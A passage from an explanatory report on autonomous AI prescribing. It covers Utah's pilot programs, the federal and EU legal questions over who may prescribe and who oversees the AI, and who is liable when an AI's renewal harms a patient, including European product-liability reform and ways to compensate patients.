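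Doctors check each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, and according to the office's FAQ, two doctors must approve each one. For the next 400 patients, the AI sends the prescription and a doctor reviews it within the week. After that, doctors check at least 10% each month. To leave the first stage, the AI's decisions must match the doctors' at least 95% of the time, and it must never miss a "hard stop", a condition that excludes a patient, such as severe acne, pregnancy or breastfeeding.

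Acne is a good choice for a first diagnosis. The wrong cream will usually cause no more than redness or peeling, and new photographs can show whether the treatment is working. The main dangers are that a patient doesn't know she is pregnant, or that the "spot" is a skin cancer and the cream delays its diagnosis. HealthDay's November 4 article gives no results.

The state also handled the licensing board differently. Nolla met with the board before approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. For new proposals, the office now consults a working group of board members and requires outside evaluators to examine the technology.

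Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two other pilots that Utah announced on the same day. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will use patients' questionnaire answers to diagnose pelvic floor problems and draft exercise plans. Licensed professionals will review both companies' decisions at first.

Stanford law professor Michelle Mello had warned of "scope creep", in which a company gets approval for an AI system and then changes it significantly with less scrutiny. Utah's expansion is a little different, because each company had to apply separately. But the state let an AI start new treatments before it had let any Doctronic renewal go out unchecked, so it can't have based that decision on evidence that unchecked renewals were safe. A better argument for the decision is that an acne cream is less dangerous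 than a blood thinner, even if starting a prescription is a bigger legal step than renewing one.

### What a state cannot waive

In *Utah's Prescription-Renewal Pilot Program* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2026), Sara Gerke of the University of Illinois, Glenn Cohen of Harvard and Ravi Parikh of Emory University question whether the pilot is legal under federal law. Gerke explains their argument in Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*.

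If the software is a medical device, the FDA would normally have to review it before anyone used it, even in a pilot. Doctronic's tool does not appear to have had such a review. It is also unclear whether an AI may prescribe at all. Federal law requires a prescriber to authorize a refill and defines a prescriber as a "practitioner licensed by law". Gerke reads this to mean a human. If she is right, FDA clearance alone would not make Doctronic's pilot legal.

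According to AP, Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. They would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Their position has some basis because federal law bars the FDA from interfering when a practitioner uses a legally marketed device on a patient. But that protection applies only if there is a practitioner and the device is already legal to sell, and both are in dispute.

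Utah has a better answer to the question of who prescribes. Every prescription in its pilots carries the name of a licensed doctor, who approves it directly or sets the protocol that the AI follows. Doctors already write standing orders that nurses carry out, and the clinicians in the insulin trial approved dosing rules in much the same way. However, the Doctronic contract describes the AI as authorizing the renewal, and it protects doctors who only lend their names. It becomes harder to call a doctor the prescriber as her role shrinks to that.

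Utah's contract leaves federal law in force, and the office says its pilots don't interfere with the FDA's authority. The state can promise only that it won't enforce its own rules.

### The FDA's choices

Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation in 2016. To qualify, the software must advise a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendation. Software that analyzes medical images or signals, such as an ECG, is still a device.

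In January 2026, the FDA loosened its reading of this exemption in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*. It had previously expected exempt software to offer a clinician several options. Under the new guidance, it does not intend to enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

This helps companies whose software advises doctors, but not those that want to remove the doctor. In its first phase, Doctronic could at least argue that its AI advises the doctor who approves the renewal, although the AI deals directly with patients. It could no longer argue this in the second phase, when the prescription goes out before any doctor has seen it. Removing the doctor's review may therefore turn the same software into a device that needs the FDA's permission.

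The FDA told AP that it had not authorized any AI chatbots, but it has taken no action against the pilot. Gerke thinks the agency might choose not to enforce the law. That would let the pilot continue, but patients would have no assurance that a federal regulator had examined the software. The companies would also run the risk that a later administration could start enforcing the law after thousands of patients had come to depend on the service.

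Trump administration officials have backed the Utah pilot and plan to offer more than $50 million in research awards for conversational AI that delivers heart care, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine*. ARPA-H, the federal health research agency that has asked for an AI to manage heart failure, runs the awards program, and Doctronic is among the companies supporting it. The government is therefore helping to develop products that its own regulator may have to evaluate.

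Congress could end the present uncertainty over who may prescribe by passing the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), introduced by Representative David Schweikert. The bill would let an AI count as a practitioner licensed by law if the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized it. State law would also have to authorize the AI to prescribe the drug, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. Doctronic might still not qualify, because a promise not to enforce a law is arguably not the same as a law that authorizes AI to prescribe.

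### Human oversight in Europe

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. The amount of oversight required depends on the system's risk, setting and autonomy.

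Article 14 does not require a clinician to approve each decision. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data. A hospital could therefore comply with a human on the loop, as long as that person had the training, authority and means to intervene. This is consistent with Europe's certification of ChestLink for normal chest X-rays.

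The duty applies alongside medical device law. Under EU device rules, an independent body must assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment before a company can sell it. AI that needs such an assessment also counts as high-risk under the AI Act, and the company can use a single procedure to prove that it meets both laws. So the EU generally requires evidence about the product before patients use it, while Utah gathers much of its evidence during use.

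According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July postponed companies' high-risk duties, including those in Article 14. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses the act lists separately, which include emergency triage, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Device law applies in the meantime.

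Certification would not let an AI prescribe in the EU. The EU's 2011 directive on cross-border healthcare defines a prescription as one issued by a member of a regulated health profession who is legally entitled to issue it, and each country decides which professionals those are. Under current rules, a company offering Doctronic's service in France would therefore need a certificate for its software and a French doctor to issue the prescriptions.

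## Who answers for harm from an AI's decision

When a state lets an AI treat patients, it does not settle who pays if the AI harms one. In the United States, that is mostly a question for state courts, which apply rules that judges and legislatures developed for human professionals and physical products.

### One death and three defendants

Suppose a 70-year-old woman takes warfarin, a blood thinner, to prevent strokes. A cardiologist starts her on amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug that strengthens warfarin's effect, so she needs a lower dose and extra blood tests. Three weeks later, an AI at her usual clinic misses the new drug and renews the warfarin at the old dose. She bleeds into her brain and dies. A doctor at the clinic supervises the AI but never saw this renewal.

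To win a negligence case against the doctor, the family must prove that she owed the patient a duty of care, that she fell short of what a reasonably competent doctor would have done, and that this caused the death and the family's loss. Since she never saw the renewal, they would have to argue that she supervised the AI inadequately, for example by letting it renew warfarin without a recent blood test. The family would normally need another doctor to testify about competent supervision, but few doctors have supervised software that acts alone, so the standard is uncertain.

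Causation may be even harder to prove, because the family usually has to show that proper supervision would more likely than not have saved her. If it would have saved 40 of 100 such patients, the family gets nothing in a state that applies this rule strictly. Some states would award them 40% of the damages for the lost chance. The doctor could also blame the cardiologist, or the pharmacist who dispensed both drugs.

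The clinic has to pay for its employees' negligence. If a nurse had missed the amiodarone, the clinic would normally be liable even if it had chosen and trained her well. But software is not an employee, so the family must show that the clinic itself was careless, for example because it never tested the software or ignored earlier errors. Replacing the nurse with software can therefore make the same mistake harder to sue over.

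The family could sue the developer, claiming that the software was a defective product. In many states they would have to show that a safer design was feasible, such as one that rechecks a pharmacy database before each renewal. They might first have to persuade the court that software is a product. If the court considers it a service, they must prove that the developer was negligent.

Federal approval can also protect a developer. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks most state-law claims that a device's design was unsafe. Most AI devices go through lighter reviews, which generally don't block these claims, and software the FDA never reviewed has no such protection. A company that both builds the AI and runs the clinic, as Doctronic does in Utah, is less able to shift blame because a patient's family can sue it in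 both roles.

### Changing one fact at a time

If the doctor had approved the renewal in ten seconds, the case against her would be stronger, since the log would record how briefly she looked. The family would still have to prove that a proper check would have revealed the amiodarone. If her screen showed only what the AI had gathered, she might not have found it even in ten minutes.

The ten seconds she spent on each renewal are also evidence against the clinic. At that speed she could approve 360 an hour, but if a proper check takes three minutes, she could properly check only 20. A clinic that gave her 200 an hour must have known she couldn't check them properly.

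US judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a three-minute check costs $10 of the doctor's time, the AI misses a fatal interaction in 1 of 20,000 warfarin renewals, and the check catches half of these. The clinic would spend $400,000 per life saved, so skipping the check looks careless. If the fatal error rate for an acne cream were 1 in 20 million, the same check would cost $400 million per life saved, and few people would call skipping it careless.

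If the doctor had 15 minutes to veto the renewal and did nothing, her liability would depend largely on whether she was supposed to be watching. She would probably be negligent if she was on duty to watch the screen and ignored it. If the clinic had also assigned her a full list of patients, the family would have a better case against the clinic.

With no clinician involved, the family would have to rely on claims against the clinic and the developer. Makers of drugs and devices can often meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor, but here the developer would probably have to warn the patient directly. Gerke argues in Technology Networks that federal law requires a human prescriber. If so, the renewal may also have been illegal. Many states treat breaking a safety law as negligence or as evidence of it, so the family might not need an expert to define careful supervision.

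Finally, suppose the AI detected the amiodarone and blocked the renewal, but the doctor overruled it. The developer has a good defense, and the doctor and the clinic that employs her face a serious risk of liability. But an AI's warning does not set the legal standard. If 49 of its last 50 warnings had been false, a competent doctor might reasonably have overruled this one too.

### The moral crumple zone

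A doctor who approves renewals in ten seconds may take the blame for a system she barely controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human closest to an automated system can similarly take the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

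One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the plane. They made serious mistakes, but they had not designed the system, which returned control to them just as their speed readings became unreliable.

Likewise, the doctor probably didn't choose how many renewals she gets, what her screen shows or which drugs the AI may renew. Perhaps nobody has taken responsibility for justifying those choices. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* calls this kind of choice an "unclaimed decision".

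The usual argument for holding the reviewing doctor liable is that a reviewer who risks nothing has little reason to check. Liability also gives her a reason to refuse to sign cases she has no time to read. If the clinic needs her signature, it must slow down or hire another doctor. Negligence law offers her some protection, because a doctor who had no fair chance of finding an error should not be liable for missing it.

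This reply is convincing only if the doctor is free to refuse. An employee who approves 20 renewals an hour while her colleagues approve 200 may lose her job long before anyone sues her. Malpractice insurance usually pays the damages, so a lawsuit mainly threatens her record and reputation. The prescribers LaRocco and colleagues surveyed held organizations more responsible than individuals, and organizations do control the staffing and software.

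### How mock jurors judge doctors

Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, but lawyers settle them partly based on what they think a jury would do. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* reports an experiment in which 2,000 US adults judged a doctor who had harmed a patient. Each person read one of four scenarios, in which an AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The doctor was choosing the dose of a chemotherapy drug, according to Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*.

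When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting its advice than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice did not similarly soften their judgment, even though the doctor then provided standard care.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues had more than 1,300 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

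| What the AI did | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it, but the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

Overruling a correct AI clearly made the radiologist look worse to jurors. Jurors blamed a radiologist who had missed the same thing as the AI about as much as one who had worked without AI, which supports Elish. The small differences between the two could be due to chance.

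How the radiologist uses the AI also matters. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, in which mock jurors considered the case of a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Roughly three-quarters sided with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result, compared with just over half if the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with its result.

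To reduce its legal risk, a hospital might therefore have radiologists read every scan twice, even where the second reading delays treatment and catches few errors. The results also support Toro-Tobon's point that agreeing with the AI is legally safer for a doctor, so fear of liability could increase automation bias.

In the brain-bleed case, participants were more forgiving of the doctor when they heard the AI's error rate. These experiments are only a rough guide to real verdicts. Stremitzer, one of the researchers in the chemotherapy study, told Relias Media that the experiment is "just one piece of the complex picture". Participants read short written cases, while real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with one another.

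### Europe's new rules for defective software

European patients are getting a stronger claim against developers. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), treats software as a product, including AI that runs in the cloud. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless.

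Directive (EU) 2024/2853 originally covered products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December", so the new rules also cover products from December 9. Older software stays under the old rules unless an update or its own learning changes it substantially, in which case it counts as a new product.

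Suppose the warfarin patient lived in Germany and a company there had sold the AI in 2027. Her family's claim would go through these steps:

1. **Defect.** Software is defective if it lacks the safety that people may reasonably expect or that the law requires. The court can consider how the AI learns after release and how updates affect it. Missing a well-known interaction would probably count. It is less clear whether a rare mistake makes an AI defective if it makes fewer mistakes than doctors do.
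2. **Disclosure.** If the family presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, such as the AI's log and records of similar errors. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the software was defective.
3. **Burden of proof.** The court also presumes a defect if the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the death, is likely. The developer can then try to prove otherwise.

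Disclosure will probably make the most difference, because US plaintiffs can already demand a company's documents but many Europeans can't. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany has gone further by letting courts order third parties to disclose evidence. The family could therefore seek the clinic's records even if they sued only the developer.

A developer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. But if the defect came from a faulty update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, the developer cannot escape liability by showing that it appeared after the sale. A doctor's careless approval also does not reduce what the developer owes the patient. In Europe, a nominal reviewer will therefore shield the developer less from liability, although the developer may still try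 to recover some of the money from the reviewer or the clinic.

The directive doesn't make it easier to sue the doctor or the clinic, whose liability depends on national law. A separate AI Liability Directive would have helped with claims based on carelessness, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, according to Micallef Grimaud (2026) in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*. The AI Act will give hospitals duties, and breaching them could support a claim of carelessness. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act* that hospitals must keep logs and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and a doctor with ten seconds per case arguably lacks that support.

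### Which countries have adopted the rules

Each EU country must pass its own law to put the directive into effect, and many were late. The table combines the count in Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), made about four months before the deadline, with later news from Germany and Austria.

| Progress | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft published | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
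| First steps, no published draft | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Some of these countries may have made progress since. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) still listed Lithuania as unfinished in November, but Reed Smith gives the Lithuanian act's number and date. Austria had no government bill in parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by then. Sweden's proposed law would take effect on January 1, 2027, three weeks late, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

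These delays matter because a patient generally can't sue a private company directly under a directive. Until Spain passes its law, for example, a Spanish family would have to sue the developer under the older rules, which judges would interpret in line with the directive as far as they could. The laws will also differ between countries. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may make the presumptions easier to use there.

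The United Kingdom may follow. Its Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI as products, but the final report is not expected until late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

### Acting fast or waiting

Courts see more of the harm from wrong decisions than from late ones. When an AI kills a patient by giving him the wrong drug, his family can point to that decision, but the family of a patient who dies waiting for a doctor to approve the right drug may never know that he could have been saved.

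This can make waiting cheaper for a hospital even when more patients die as a result. Suppose that among 10,000 emergency patients, letting the AI act at once leads to 10 deaths from its errors. Waiting for a doctor's review reduces these to 4 but adds 12 deaths from delay, so acting at once saves 6 lives overall. Suppose also that families sue successfully over half of the deaths from errors but only 1 in 12 of the deaths from delay. The hospital would pay for 5 deaths if the AI acted at once and for 3 if it waited.

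The table shows several proposed remedies applied to the same invented numbers, on the assumption that hospitals pay for their own insurance and compensation funds in proportion to the payouts they cause.

| Rule | Deaths the hospital pays for if the AI acts at once | Deaths it pays for if the AI waits | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence suits alone | 5 | 3 | Waiting |
| Mandatory insurance | 5 | 3 | Waiting |
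| Developer liable for autonomous errors | 0 | 3 | Acting at once |
| No-fault fund for AI errors only | 10 | 4 | Waiting |
| No-fault fund for errors and avoidable delays | 10 | 16 | Acting at once |

The AMA wants developers to be liable for defective products, and the company behind the IDx-DR eye test has accepted responsibility for its system's diagnoses. This makes the party best able to fix the software pay for its errors. But the developer would now pay for the 5 deaths, so it would be the one with a reason to wait. It might add a doctor's approval just so the software counts as "decision support" and escapes the stricter rule. Liability should therefore depend on whether the doctor had the time, information and authority to stop the error, not merely on whether someone clicked "approve".

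Mandatory insurance would make sure a small company can compensate injured patients. Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic had already bought malpractice insurance for its AI. Insurers could charge less for software with a good safety record, but a new system has almost no record. Insurers also face the risk that one faulty update harms thousands of patients at once. If an update killed 2,000 people and each family received $1 million, the payouts would total $2 billion.

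A no-fault compensation fund pays the family without requiring proof of carelessness or a defect. The United States has compensated people injured by vaccines this way since 1988, using a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. If an AI's renewals caused one death per million and the fund paid $1 million for each death, a fee of $1 per renewal would cover the payments. The family would still have to show that the renewal caused the death.

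A flat fee would give companies little financial reason to prevent errors, so careful developers should pay less. Unless the fund also paid for avoidable delays, it would favor waiting. Compensating for delays is harder because someone has to establish that earlier treatment would have helped, but Sweden's patient insurance already compensates some patients for late diagnoses. An AI's log could make such claims easier to prove by showing when the software reached its decision and how long the patient then waited for a doctor.
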